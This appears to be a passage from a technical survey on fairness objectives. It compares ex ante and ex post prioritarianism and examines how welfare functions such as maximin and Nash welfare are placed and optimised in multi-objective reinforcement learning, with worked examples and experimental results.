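Gustafsson uses this reversal to object to the ex ante view by that view's own standards. Suppose the planner chooses after the coin toss. The planner can give Ann and Bob 36 each, or give one of them 100 and the other 0. Ann would get the 100 after heads, and Bob would get it after tails.

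| Plan | Ann's expectation before the toss | Bob's expectation before the toss | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 36 each | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| Unequal only after heads | 68 | 18 | 12.5 |
| Unequal only after tails | 18 | 68 | 12.5 |
| Always unequal | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

No uncertainty is left by the time the planner chooses. Whichever way the coin has landed, ex ante prioritarianism then gives 36 each a score of 12 and the unequal option a score of 10. A planner who follows the view therefore always gives 36 each, although always choosing the unequal option would have given both people better prospects. Gustafsson proves that for every strictly concave f, there is a case of this kind.

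Ex ante prioritarianism violates a sequential version of the ex ante Pareto principle, which compares whole plans instead of single choices. Ex post prioritarianism violates it too, but the violation undermines a main reason for preferring the ex ante view, which was supposed to respect everyone's expectations.

One might reply that the "always unequal" plan isn't available, because the planner knows they won't stick to it. Gustafsson answers that they would abandon it only because they follow the rule being evaluated.

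A more promising reply is to be resolute, which means choosing the best plan at the start and sticking to it. The planner then has to decide which moment counts as the start. If the start is each agent's first choice, the problem returns when one person decides after heads and another after tails. If it is the beginning of time, the planner needs expectations for people who might never have existed, and these may have no definite value. Also, after heads, nothing is uncertain and the planner could give Ann and Bob 36 each, but a resolute planner gives Ann 100 and Bob nothing, which the Priority View was meant to rule out.

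### Ord's counterexample

Ord (2015), in *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism*, presses a harder case against the ex post view. Here both people share the same luck.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expectations | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gamble | 4, 4 | 100, 100 | 52, 52 | 12 |
| Unequal certainty | 36, 49 | 36, 49 | 36, 49 | 13 |

When f is the square root, the ex post view favours the second option, even though it gives both people worse expectations and a lower expected total, and creates inequality where the gamble would create none. Redescribing the people doesn't justify this choice, because the gamble treats everyone identically on heads and on tails. The full-information argument doesn't justify it either, because the second option would be better after heads but worse after tails. The ex ante view avoids the problem because it scores the gamble at 14.4 and the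 second option, which is certain, at 13.

Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug replied that prioritarians give inequality no weight in itself, and so have no reason to find Ord's case more troubling than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, finds this reply unsatisfactory, because utilitarians couldn't dismiss every objection about distribution just by saying they don't care about distribution. And, as Ord observed, many people became prioritarians because they preferred more equal distributions and wanted a way to support them without supporting levelling down.

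Alexandrie answers that prioritarians do not have to accept the ex post formula. Under expected utility theory, the planner scores each outcome and maximises the expected score. Any increasing transformation of Σ f(uᵢ) ranks outcomes the same way, so the prioritarian ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which scores to use, and that choice can change the ranking of gambles.

### The equally-distributed equivalent

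The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed one such transformation in 2010. It converts each outcome's score to an equivalent level shared by everyone, as the table of Atkinson scores did earlier:

EDE(u) = f⁻¹((f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ))/n)

The planner then maximises the expected value of this level, called the equally-distributed equivalent. In Ord's case it is 4 after heads and 100 after tails, which average 52. The unequal option has an equivalent of ((6 + 7)/2)² = 42.25, so the planner chooses the shared gamble. In the coin case, one person gets 100 and the other 0 however the coin lands, so the equivalent is always (10/2)² = 25 and the planner chooses 36 each instead.

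This method is averse to inequality between people but neutral about risks that everyone shares. It violates ex ante Pareto when people's luck differs, as in the coin case, and respects it when everyone faces the same risk. If Ann is the only person, the method selects the coin, because 50 is more than 36.

However, the answer may depend on people the choice cannot affect. Suppose Ann chooses between 36 and the coin while Bob's utility stays fixed. If Bob is at 0, the coin is better, with an expected equivalent of 12.5 against 9 for the certain option. If Bob is at 100, the certain option is better, with 64 against 62.5. The effect also accumulates across unaffected people, so the planner refuses Ann the gamble if more than seven others are each at just 1. In a large population, the method can therefore be as cautious about one person's private risks as the ex post view.

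Some philosophers deny that Fleurbaey's method is prioritarian. David McCarthy defines prioritarianism partly by a condition called anteriority, which says that two options are equally good if they give each person the same chances of the same levels. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 0 or 1. Under anteriority, it doesn't matter whether they win together or one wins exactly when the other loses. Fleurbaey's method prefers that they win together, giving that option an expected equivalent of 0.5 and the other 0.25. Alexandrie replies that Parfit's original lecture was about distribution between people and didn't discuss risk, so anteriority need not be part of the view's core. Winning together also offers a chance that nobody ends up at 0, which someone could value without caring about inequality.

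### The 2025 axioms

Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, worked out exactly which assumptions lead to the ex post view. With at least three people, a ranking of options is ex post prioritarian if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

1. Without risk, making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement.
2. Without risk, the ranking satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle.
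3. Small changes in people's utilities don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
4. The ranking follows the expected value of some score for outcomes.
5. The ranking is separable even under risk, so people who are unaffected in every state don't matter.

Ex ante prioritarianism fails the fourth axiom, and Fleurbaey's method fails the fifth. Adler and colleagues defend the fifth by pointing out that the population includes the dead, so without this axiom, new archaeological evidence that Cleopatra had a miserable life could change which public policy is best today.

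They also adapted the axioms to sufficientarianism, the view that what matters most is for everyone to have enough. Their ex post version applies an increasing function to utilities, then minimises the expected shortfall below a threshold, and considers gains above the threshold only to break ties. With a threshold of 40, it ranks everyone having 40 for certain above a gamble in which everyone gets 39 with a one-in-a-million chance and 100 otherwise. Ex post prioritarianism with a square-root function ranks the gamble higher.

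Such absolute priority cannot satisfy both the first and fourth axioms, because no single numerical score can put every shortfall, however small, ahead of all gains above the threshold and still count those gains. A planner can satisfy the fourth axiom by ignoring gains above the threshold, but must then rate two outcomes as equally good even when one makes well-off people better off and no one worse off.

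### Which premise each view gives up

Adler and colleagues also proved that no ranking can satisfy all of the following:

- If everyone faces the same risk under each of two options, and the expectations are equal, the options are equally good.
- Unaffected people don't change the ranking.
- Equalising utilities within each state, without changing any state's total, is an improvement.

The proof needs only three people and a fair coin. At first, all three get 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Moving one person's win to tails makes the totals 2 on heads and 1 on tails. Equalising within each state would then be an improvement, giving everyone ⅔ on heads and ⅓ on tails. But that would only be as good as the start, because in both cases everyone faces the same risk as everyone else, with an expectation of ½. So moving one person's win made things worse. Since people unaffected by a change have no bearing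 on whether it makes things better or worse, moving the second and third people's wins must each make things worse again. Yet all three now get 1 on tails and 0 on heads, which is as good as where they began.

Ex post prioritarianism violates the first condition and Fleurbaey's method violates the second. Ex ante prioritarianism violates the third, because it is indifferent to equalising within states if everyone's expectation stays the same. The table shows the resulting choices, where f is the square root for the three prioritarian views.

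| View | Ann and Bob: coin or 36 each | Ann alone: coin or 36 | Ord's case | Premise it must give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarianism | Coin | Coin | Shared gamble | An option with a better outcome in every state is better |
| Ex post prioritarianism | 36 each | 36 | Unequal certainty | An option with higher expectations for everyone is better, even when all share the same risk |
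| Expected equivalent | 36 each | Coin | Shared gamble | Unaffected people don't change the ranking |
| Plain sum | Coin | Coin | Shared gamble | A lossless transfer to a worse-off person is an improvement |

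## Stochastic policies and the placing of the welfare function

The philosophical dispute between the ex ante and ex post views becomes a practical choice when a designer writes a reward function. The designer can apply the welfare function to the parties' expected returns, to their returns in each episode, or to their rewards at each step. Let rᵢ(t) be party i's reward at step t and Gᵢ = Σ γᵗ rᵢ(t) its return in one episode. For maximin, the three placements are:

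- on expectations (ex ante): min over i of E[Gᵢ]
- per episode (ex post): E[min over i of Gᵢ]
- per step: E[Σ γᵗ × min over i of rᵢ(t)]

Suppose an agent has one unit to give away at each of two steps. It can give the whole unit to one of two parties or split it between them, but splitting wastes a fifth of the unit, so each party gets 0.4. The table shows the undiscounted scores of three policies under each placement of the welfare function.

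| Policy | On expectations | Per episode | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and give both units to the winner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Give each party one unit in turn | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Split both units | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The ex ante objective ranks the coin flip and taking turns equally. The ex post objective selects taking turns, and the per-step objective selects the wasteful split.

For every policy, the scores never rise from left to right. The lowest reward at each step is at most party j's reward, so the discounted sum of the lowest rewards is at most Gⱼ. This holds for every party j, so the sum is also at most the lowest return in the episode. Averaged over episodes, the per-step value is therefore at most the per-episode value. Similarly, the lowest return in an episode is at most Gⱼ, so its average is at most E[Gⱼ] for every j, and therefore at most the lowest expected return.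 Because both inequalities hold for every policy, they also hold for the best value achievable under each placement.

The second inequality holds for any concave welfare function, by Jensen's inequality. The first holds for the minimum and the geometric mean but can fail for a prioritarian sum. If f is the square root and one party receives one unit at each of two steps, the per-step score is 1 + 1 = 2 and the per-episode score is √2 ≈ 1.41. Applying f at each step therefore rewards spreading a single party's gains over time, which is unrelated to priority between people.

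### One episode or many

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* argues for the ex post placement with an example. One policy gives two parties either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance. Another always gives each party slightly less than 0.5. The first policy's expected returns are (0.5, 0.5), so if the designer applies Nash welfare (here, the geometric mean) to expected returns, it scores 0.5, slightly higher than the second. But under the first policy, one party or the other gets nothing in every episode, so the policy's Nash welfare per episode is always 0, while the second policy's is still just under 0.5.

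This matters less if the same people live through many episodes. If the first policy runs a thousand times for the same two people, each will end up with about 500 units. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, accept the ex ante objective for repeated decisions of this kind, but note that it does not optimise welfare in any particular episode.

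Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, study a planner who must ration a fixed stock, such as medical supplies early in the COVID-19 pandemic, among parties whose needs become known one at a time. A party's fill rate is the share of its demand that the planner meets. Manshadi et al. mainly use the ex post objective because people in a disaster experience only one outcome. But they also value a high ex ante score because it reduces systematic bias against a particular party, such as the last to ask. The two scores are equal only if the same party has the lowest fill rate, or ties for it, every time.

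One of their examples shows how the ex ante score can break a tie. Two parties' demands are equally likely to be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1). The stock is 1, and a party with no demand counts as fully served. If the first party asks for 1, the planner must decide how much to give before learning whether the second party will need anything.

| Given to the first party | First party's expected fill rate | Second party's expected fill rate | Average of the lowest fill rate |
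|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The ex post objective ranks the three equally, while the ex ante objective selects two thirds. The rule that Manshadi and colleagues propose also selects two thirds, because it divides the remaining stock in proportion to present demand, which is 1 here, and expected future demand, which is ½.

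They proved that this rule gives the best possible worst-case guarantee under both objectives. When expected demand is well above supply, its ex post score with n parties is at least (n + 1)/(2n) of the fill rate possible if demand were certain, which is 75 per cent for two parties and close to 50 per cent for many. The ex ante guarantee does not depend on the number of parties. Another rule may do better for a particular pattern of demand.

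### Why the ex post objective needs memory

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that maximizing the ex post Nash objective is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain constant factor of the best score. The result holds even if nothing is random and the agent knows every state.

The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into a reinforcement learning task. The problem is to divide indivisible items, such as a house, a car and a piano, among several people so that Nash welfare is close to its maximum. Each item becomes a state, and each action gives that item to one person, who receives their value for it as a reward. An episode goes through the items once, so a policy with high Nash welfare gives a division with high Nash welfare. An efficient algorithm for finding near-optimal policies would therefore solve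 the division problem efficiently too.

The ex ante version of the problem is much easier. A 50 per cent chance of getting the piano adds half its value to a person's expected return, so randomising in effect makes the items divisible. The best division in expectation can then be found by solving a convex programme.

The ex post objective also requires the agent to remember what each party has received. In another example from the same paper, chance gives one unit to one of n parties, and the agent then gives one unit each to all but one of them. If the agent remembers who has already received a unit, it can leave that party out, and everyone ends up with 1. The current state doesn't contain this information, so an agent without memory can only guess whom to leave out. It guesses correctly with probability 1/n, and a wrong guess leaves someone with nothing, which makes Nash welfare zero.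 Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, compared with 1 for an agent with memory.

Guessing achieves the full score on the ex ante objective. If the agent leaves out each party with equal probability, each party's expected return is 1/n from the first step and (n − 1)/n from the second, a total of 1. More generally, expected returns depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, as in the linear programme for maximin. A stochastic policy without memory can match any achievable frequencies.

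This limits the significance of a theorem by Siddique and colleagues, who proved that policies with memory do at least as well on an ex ante rank-weighted objective as policies without it. If the memoryless policy may be stochastic, the best achievable score is the same with or without memory. But memory can help a deterministic policy, which can then alternate between actions instead of choosing among them at random.

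Memory can also make individual episodes fairer without lowering either party's expected return. In the one-state maximin problem described earlier, tossing a coin at every step gives both parties an expected return of 15, but the lower of the two returns in each episode averages only about 12. If the agent instead always helps whichever party has received less so far, both parties get 15 in every episode.

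### Learning with a record of past rewards

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* introduces Welfare Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a record of what each party has already received. For each action in each state, it stores an estimate of each party's future reward, rather than the single estimate that ordinary Q-learning stores. At each step, the agent adds these estimates to the recorded rewards and takes the action with the highest welfare for the combined totals.

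The algorithm's weakness is that it ignores past rewards when it updates its estimates, because the update is based on later choices maximising the welfare of future rewards alone. Suppose two parties have received (0, 10), and the agent can now give them either (1, 1) or (10, 0). The second option is much better, because it brings the totals to (10, 10). An agent facing this choice directly will take the second option. But one step earlier, its estimates are based on it choosing (1, 1), since (10, 0) has a Nash welfare of 0 by itself. The agent may therefore avoid a state that would have led to the best result.

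The paper's proof that the estimates converge assumes that similar tables of estimates always produce similar updates. This assumption fails near a tie. If the next state offers (10, 1) and (1, 10), a tiny change in either can switch the update from one list to the other. Convergence is therefore not guaranteed in general, though the algorithm did converge in the experiments, more slowly with more parties.

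In those experiments, a taxi served several routes in one task and an agent gathered gold, gems and swords in the other. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare in both. An agent that used the same estimates without the record of past rewards did worse. An agent with fixed weights had the highest total in the taxi task but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made it serve every route. A policy that switched between specialists, one for each route, came close to Welfare Q-learning in the taxi task but did worse at gathering.

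Peng and colleagues avoid the faulty forecasts by including past rewards in the value function itself. Let R be the list of rewards received so far, t the number of steps left and T the length of the episode. Their version of the Bellman equation is

V(s, R, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1)

with V(s, R, 0) = W(R). The welfare function is applied only once, to the final totals. Because R can take a huge number of values, their algorithm, RAVI, rounds each party's total down to a multiple of some number α. If W is smooth and α is small enough, the result is provably close to optimal.

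The computation required grows exponentially with the number of parties. With 100 steps and α = 1, RAVI has to evaluate about 10,000 combinations of totals in every state for two parties, and 10 billion for five. The table compares RAVI's average scores on a taxi task over ten runs with those of the better of two switching policies.

| Parties | Nash: RAVI | Nash: Welfare Q-learning | Nash: switching | Minimum: RAVI | Minimum: Welfare Q-learning | Minimum: switching |
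|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RAVI was clearly best with four or five parties, but with two, switching between specialists achieved a higher minimum. A near-optimal algorithm should not lose to such a simple policy. RAVI may have lost because α = 1 was coarser than the guarantee requires.

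### When randomising helps

Suppose an agent picks one of several policies at random before an episode starts. Its ex post score is the average of those policies' scores, so randomising may break ties but cannot raise the score above that of the best policy. Under an ex ante objective, the agent can score higher by randomising than by following any one of those policies, as in the one-state maximin problem, because the designer averages each party's returns before applying the welfare function.

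Siddique and colleagues tested three versions of a learning algorithm: one without memory, one with memory, and one with both memory and random choices. In their sea otter simulation, welfare rose with each addition. In a task where an agent gathered gold, gems and stones, the version with random choices again had the highest welfare, but its returns were less equal because it collected more in total.

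Randomising may help much less in decisions about large groups, at least under maximin. In *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026), a decision-maker such as a bank receives a score for each applicant that estimates how likely they are to repay. A deterministic policy approves everyone whose score is above a threshold, while a stochastic policy approves each applicant with a probability that rises smoothly with their score. The paper compares the trade-offs each kind of policy allows between the decision-maker's utility and two measures of fairness: the gaps between groups' average utilities, and the average utility of the worst-off group.

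The table shows results on test data when the same rule applies to every group. Each number measures the range of available trade-offs, and a value of 1 would mean that the decision-maker could achieve the best result on both objectives at once.

| Dataset | Gaps: threshold | Gaps: stochastic | Worst-off group: threshold | Worst-off group: stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
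| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| German Credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Stochastic policies often made it much easier to close gaps between groups but did almost nothing for the worst-off group. Gupta and colleagues explain this geometrically. Mixing two policies averages their utilities, which helps only where the curve of deterministic trade-offs has a break or bends inward. In their analysis, this happens under the gap measure when the decision-maker gains far more from a correct approval than it loses from a mistaken one. Under the maximin measure, the decision-maker's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

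Using a different threshold for each group often helped more than randomising. On German Credit, for example, it raised the score for gaps from 0.29 to 0.63, and adding randomisation raised it to 0.96. But treating groups differently may be illegal or ethically objectionable.

These measures are ex ante for the individual applicant. In a large group, the random choices mostly average out and have little effect on the group's average utility. But two applicants with identical scores can get different answers, and the one the bank rejects has no loan, despite having had a chance of getting one.

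### Lotteries over texts and single texts

A group that wants a joint statement on a disputed issue can draw a statement at random or settle on a single text. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use a different objective for each case. They represent each participant with a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and use the probability the model assigns to a text as a measure of how well the text suits that person.

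The lottery over texts that maximises the Nash welfare of the participants' expected utilities is in the ex ante core. This means that no coalition could make some of its members better off and none worse off by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to texts it likes. Suppose six people want text A, four want text B, and everyone gets 1 from their preferred text and 0 from the other. Maximising Nash welfare gives A a 60 per cent chance. Making A certain would fall outside the core, because the four could use their 40 per cent share to raise their expected utility from 0 to 0.4. Maximin would give each text an even chance, which is also outside the core, because the six could use their share to raise their expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6.

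Once the group publishes a text, people who dislike it gain little from having had a fair chance of a different one. For a single statement, Blair and Larson therefore maximise the lowest score among the participants, using a search that builds several partial texts at once and keeps the most promising. They measured how unlikely each finished text was under the model of the least satisfied participant, so lower numbers are better. Their best search method averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that improves drafts through critiques and votes.

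However, the search optimised the same measure that the test used, and the test covered only three issues. The Habermas Machine's texts also came from a different language model, which may have put them at a disadvantage. In a separate check, the model's scores correlated fairly weakly with people's own ratings of how much they agreed with a text, so the lowest score may not correspond to the least satisfied person.

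### When fairness in each round makes everyone worse off

Suppose an agent makes two decisions that affect the same two parties. In the first round it can give them (2, 8) or (3, 3), and in the second (8, 2) or (3, 3). Maximin is meant to protect the worst-off, but an agent that applies it to each round separately chooses (3, 3) twice, so each party ends up with 6. That is 40 per cent less than the 10 each would have received if the agent had chosen the unequal option both times.

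The same thing happens if the designer applies maximin per episode but treats each round as a separate episode, so choosing the length of an episode is also an ethical decision. A less extreme objective may avoid the problem. For example, an Atkinson objective applied to each round selects the unequal options when ρ is below about 2.36.

To fix this, the agent has to look ahead as well as remember past rewards. An agent that considers only the totals so far still chooses (3, 3) in the first round, because a minimum of 3 beats a minimum of 2. In the second round it compares totals of (11, 5) and (6, 6) and chooses (3, 3) again.

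An agent that looks ahead needs to forecast who will benefit later. Suppose the second round offers (8, 2) with probability q and (2, 8) otherwise, with (3, 3) always available. Starting with (2, 8) leads to a lowest total of 10 if the second round offers (8, 2) and 5 if it doesn't. Starting with (3, 3) guarantees a lowest total of 6. Under the ex post objective, the agent should accept the early inequality if q is above 0.2. If the same party tends to lose, equal shares in each round may be the better choice.

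A designer may also have reason to judge each round separately when later gains cannot make up for earlier losses. If 2 units of food in the first month are too few to survive on, 8 units in the second month do not compensate. They can then give each round its own minimum, or measure utility so that it reflects the lasting harm.

Separate systems can produce the same result as separate rounds. If one agent allocates jobs and another allocates loans, each may choose (3, 3) even though the two unequal options would have balanced out. Franke's *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024) raises this problem for attempts to build Rawls's principle into individual algorithms. A reply, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough to make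 a society fair.

Replacing maximin with another standard of fairness would not fully remove the difficulty. Paseau and Saunders (2015) proved in *Fairness and Aggregation* that no non-trivial theory of fairness can guarantee that separately fair distributions will also be fair together.

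## Why minimum-based and steep objectives are hard to optimise

A designer who has chosen an objective still needs an algorithm that can find a good policy for it. As the crop and traffic simulations showed, an agent can have the right objective and still fail to achieve it.

Training usually moves a policy in small steps along the objective's gradient. If the objective is a minimum, the gradient can reverse direction from one step to the next. If it uses a steep function such as the logarithm, a small error in measuring a badly-off party's return can greatly change the step's size.

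### Switching between parties

Suppose two parties have utilities θ and 1 − θ, where θ is a number the algorithm can adjust. The minimum is highest when θ = 0.5. Its slope is +1 below that point, where party 1 is worse off, and −1 above it, where party 2 is worse off. The slope doesn't shrink as θ approaches the best value, so a fixed step size keeps overshooting. With steps of 0.1 and a start at 0.45, θ alternates between 0.45 and 0.55, and the minimum never rises above 0.45.

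Adding more parties doesn't help, because an adversary gains nothing by spreading its weights across them. The weighted total is linear in the weights, so its worst case lies at a corner of the set of possible weights, as *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes. At a corner, one party has all the weight and is the only one that supplies a gradient. If no small change to the policy can help that party, the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing about helping anyone else, because maximin is indifferent to gains for everyone but the worst-off.

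*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) discusses the same difficulty for agents that learn several tasks at once, with tasks in place of parties. Training only on the worst task is wasteful when tasks have skills in common. Under a worst-task objective, an update that raises the score on the worst of ten tasks by 1 and leaves the other nine unchanged would beat one that raises all ten scores by 0.9.

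Their experiments also show that abrupt switching between tasks can make an agent lose what it has learned. One method they tested concentrates on the three unsolved tasks with the lowest returns and moves on from a task once its return passes a threshold. On a set of ten robot-arm tasks, the agent's performance on the hardest ones collapsed after it moved on, and it had to relearn them several times.

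### The soft minimum

Smaller steps towards the end of training would let θ settle, but they would also slow down everything else the agent has to learn. The usual alternative is to round off the corner in the objective. The soft minimum is

−(1/τ) log Σ exp(−τuᵢ)

where τ sets its sharpness. (This is the smoothed minimum from ERAM, with τ in place of 1/κ. It has nothing to do with the τ in the entropy bonus.) Each party's weight is proportional to exp(−τuᵢ), so weights shift gradually as parties overtake one another.

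Let m be the lowest utility. The sum inside the logarithm is at least exp(−τm) and at most n times that, so the soft minimum lies between m − ln(n)/τ and m. A policy that maximises the soft minimum therefore has a true minimum at most ln(n)/τ below the best possible. For ten parties, this bound is 0.23 at τ = 10 and 0.023 at τ = 100.

But a high τ brings the switching back. In the example with θ, the updates settle only if the step size times τ is below 2. With steps of 0.1 and τ = 10, θ goes from 0.45 to 0.496 and then to 0.500. With τ = 30, θ ends up swinging between 0.457 and 0.543, which is hardly better than with the plain minimum.

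A low τ lets many better-off parties outweigh one badly-off party. If one party is at 1 and a thousand are at 5, the worst-off party has only 5 per cent of the total weight at τ = 1, but practically all of it at τ = 10.

Corrado and colleagues soften the worst case by penalising the adversary for weighting tasks unequally. Their agent aims at a target return in each task, and the adversary favours tasks with the largest shortfall, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their convergence proof includes an error term of ln(n)/τ, where n is the number of tasks and τ is the sharpness. To come within 0.1 of the best possible worst-case shortfall on 50 tasks, the sharpness under the theorem would be about 78. Their experiment with 50 tasks used 3, which makes the error term 1.3 and the guarantee empty, since no shortfall can exceed 1. The lower value was probably a sensible choice, because learning in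 a small grid world was fastest at a sharpness of 8, and much higher values put so much practice into the hardest task that performance on the others fell.

### Cycling between the policy and the weights

Methods that adjust the policy and the adversary's weights together can cycle around the solution. One example is the one-state problem from earlier, restricted to the two actions that give the parties (3, 0) and (0, 3). If p is the probability that the agent helps party 1 and w is the adversary's weight on party 1, the solution is p = w = ½. When p is above ½, party 1 is better off than party 2, so the adversary lowers w. Once w is below ½, the agent scores more by lowering p. When p falls below ½, the adversary raises w, and once w is above ½, the agent raises p again.

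With gradient steps of size 1/60, each update changes p by a tenth of w − ½ and w by a tenth of ½ − p. The pair takes about 63 updates to circle the solution, and each lap is 37 per cent wider than the last. If the pair starts 0.1 from the solution, p or w reaches 0 or 1 after about five laps.

The averages of p and w over the updates approach the solution. Each update changes p by a tenth of w − ½, so the values of w − ½ so far add up to ten times the net change in p. The net change cannot exceed 1, so after T updates the average of w is within 10/T of ½. The same argument applies to the average of p. By the time the pair reaches the edge, both averages are within about 0.03 of the solution, although the current policy is far from it.

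*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the general result in terms of regret, which is how much more a player would have scored with the best fixed choice in hindsight. In a two-player zero-sum game, the gap between the average strategies and an equilibrium after T rounds equals the players' total regret divided by T. Many standard algorithms keep regret to roughly √T, so the gap shrinks like 1/√T. The latest strategies have no similar guarantee and can cycle or even behave chaotically.

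When training cycles between policies that favour different parties, a designer can save the policy at regular intervals and draw one of the saved policies at random before each episode. Each party's expected return is then its average return across the saved policies. But a policy saved halfway through a cycle favours one party, so this method suits an ex ante objective, which evaluates expected returns, but not an ex post one, which evaluates the returns in each episode.

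Mandal and Gan (2023) analyse a maximin algorithm of this kind in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They judge it by the lowest total that any party receives over all of training, so helping one party in odd episodes and the other in even ones counts as perfectly fair. Their guarantee under this measure is better, by a factor of the episode length, than the one they prove when every episode must be fair in expectation.

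Getting the latest policy to converge takes more work. One remedy is a penalty that pulls both players towards the middle. Both then converge, but to the solution of a slightly different game, and the designer has to match the penalty's strength to the planned length of training. Byeon and colleagues used such a penalty, but had to accept the very large bonus discussed earlier. Another remedy, optimism, counts the most recent feedback twice, so each player partly anticipates the other's next move. Cai and colleagues point out that a popular optimistic algorithm can still converge arbitrarily slowly.

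One method has each player use the running average of its own past strategies as its actual strategy. In games where payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, this turns a guarantee about average strategies into one about the latest strategies. If the players see exact payoffs for all their options, the error after T rounds falls like 1/T, so halving it takes twice as many rounds. If each player sees only a noisy payoff for the action it took, the error falls like T^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) improves the second rate to T^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. No method can guarantee a faster rate when the players don't know the game and cannot tell each other what they did.

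That limit is less of a problem for maximin training than it seems, because a single program controls both players and can share any information between them. The bigger obstacle is that expected returns are not linear in the parameters of a neural network, although they are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state.

### Noisy estimates of who is worst-off

An agent has to estimate returns from a limited number of episodes, and the minimum of several noisy estimates is, on average, lower than the true minimum. If ten parties have equal true returns and the estimation errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, the lowest estimate is on average about 1.54 standard errors below the true value. For 100 parties the figure is 2.51. If each party's return has a standard deviation of 10 units across episodes and the batch contains 25 episodes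 per party, the standard error is 2 units, so the estimated minimum for ten parties is about 3 units too low on average. Halving that error takes four times as many episodes.

The algorithm trains on whichever party has the lowest estimate, which is often a party with an unlucky batch rather than the worst-off one. This does more harm than underestimating the minimum by a constant amount, which would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Suppose nine parties have a true return of 10 and the tenth has a true return of 9, again with a standard error of 2. The tenth party comes out lowest in only about one batch in five, so about four updates in five help someone who isn't the worst-off. With sixteen times as many episodes per batch, it comes out lowest in about two batches in three.

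Slower weight updates average out some of this noise. In the grid world of Corrado and colleagues, the agent learned fastest with the smallest step they tried, which moved the weights 1 per cent of the way to their new target at each update. Larger steps caused problems when batches were small, because some batches contained no episodes of a task that the agent had already solved. The program recorded a return of zero for that task, so the task appeared to be the worst, and a large step then moved a lot of practice back to it. With several hundred episodes per batch, steps of 50 per cent worked well.

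Weights that adjust slowly also delay help to a party whose situation suddenly gets worse. If each update closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap between the weights and their correct values, measured in logarithms, halving the gap takes about 69 updates.

### Floors on the weights

Another precaution is to keep every party's weight above some floor, so that the algorithm never stops collecting information about anyone. This changes the objective in a way that a designer can calculate exactly. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, considers an adversary that must give each of n parties at least γ/n of the total weight. The adversary puts everything it has left on the worst-off party, so the agent ends up maximising

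γ × average + (1 − γ) × minimum

Of the three policies from the first section, B = (6, 7, 7) is best if γ is below a third, C = (4, 14, 14) if γ is between a third and a half, and A = (1, 20, 20) if γ is higher. Corrado and colleagues set a floor of a quarter of an equal share for most of the methods they compared with their own. Under a maximin objective, a floor that size would give the average a quarter of the weight, though they set it only to stop the agent from forgetting tasks.

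Cousins also shows why moderate versions of maximin remain tractable in simple settings. If each party's utility is a concave function of the quantities the designer controls, such as shares of a divisible good, then the objective is concave in those quantities and convex in the adversary's weights, and standard methods can solve the problem efficiently. Utility is not concave in a neural network's parameters, so this guarantee does not carry over to most learning agents.

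### Practising more on the worst task

An algorithm can apply its weights by collecting equal amounts of data from every task and multiplying each task's contribution by its weight, or by collecting more data from the tasks with high weights. Both methods give the same gradient on average, but the second estimates it more accurately. In the grid world, the hardest of four tasks needed four times as much data as the easiest for an equally accurate gradient estimate. Multiplying by weights worked worse there than weighting all tasks equally, because it slowed learning on the easy tasks without giving the hard ones more data.

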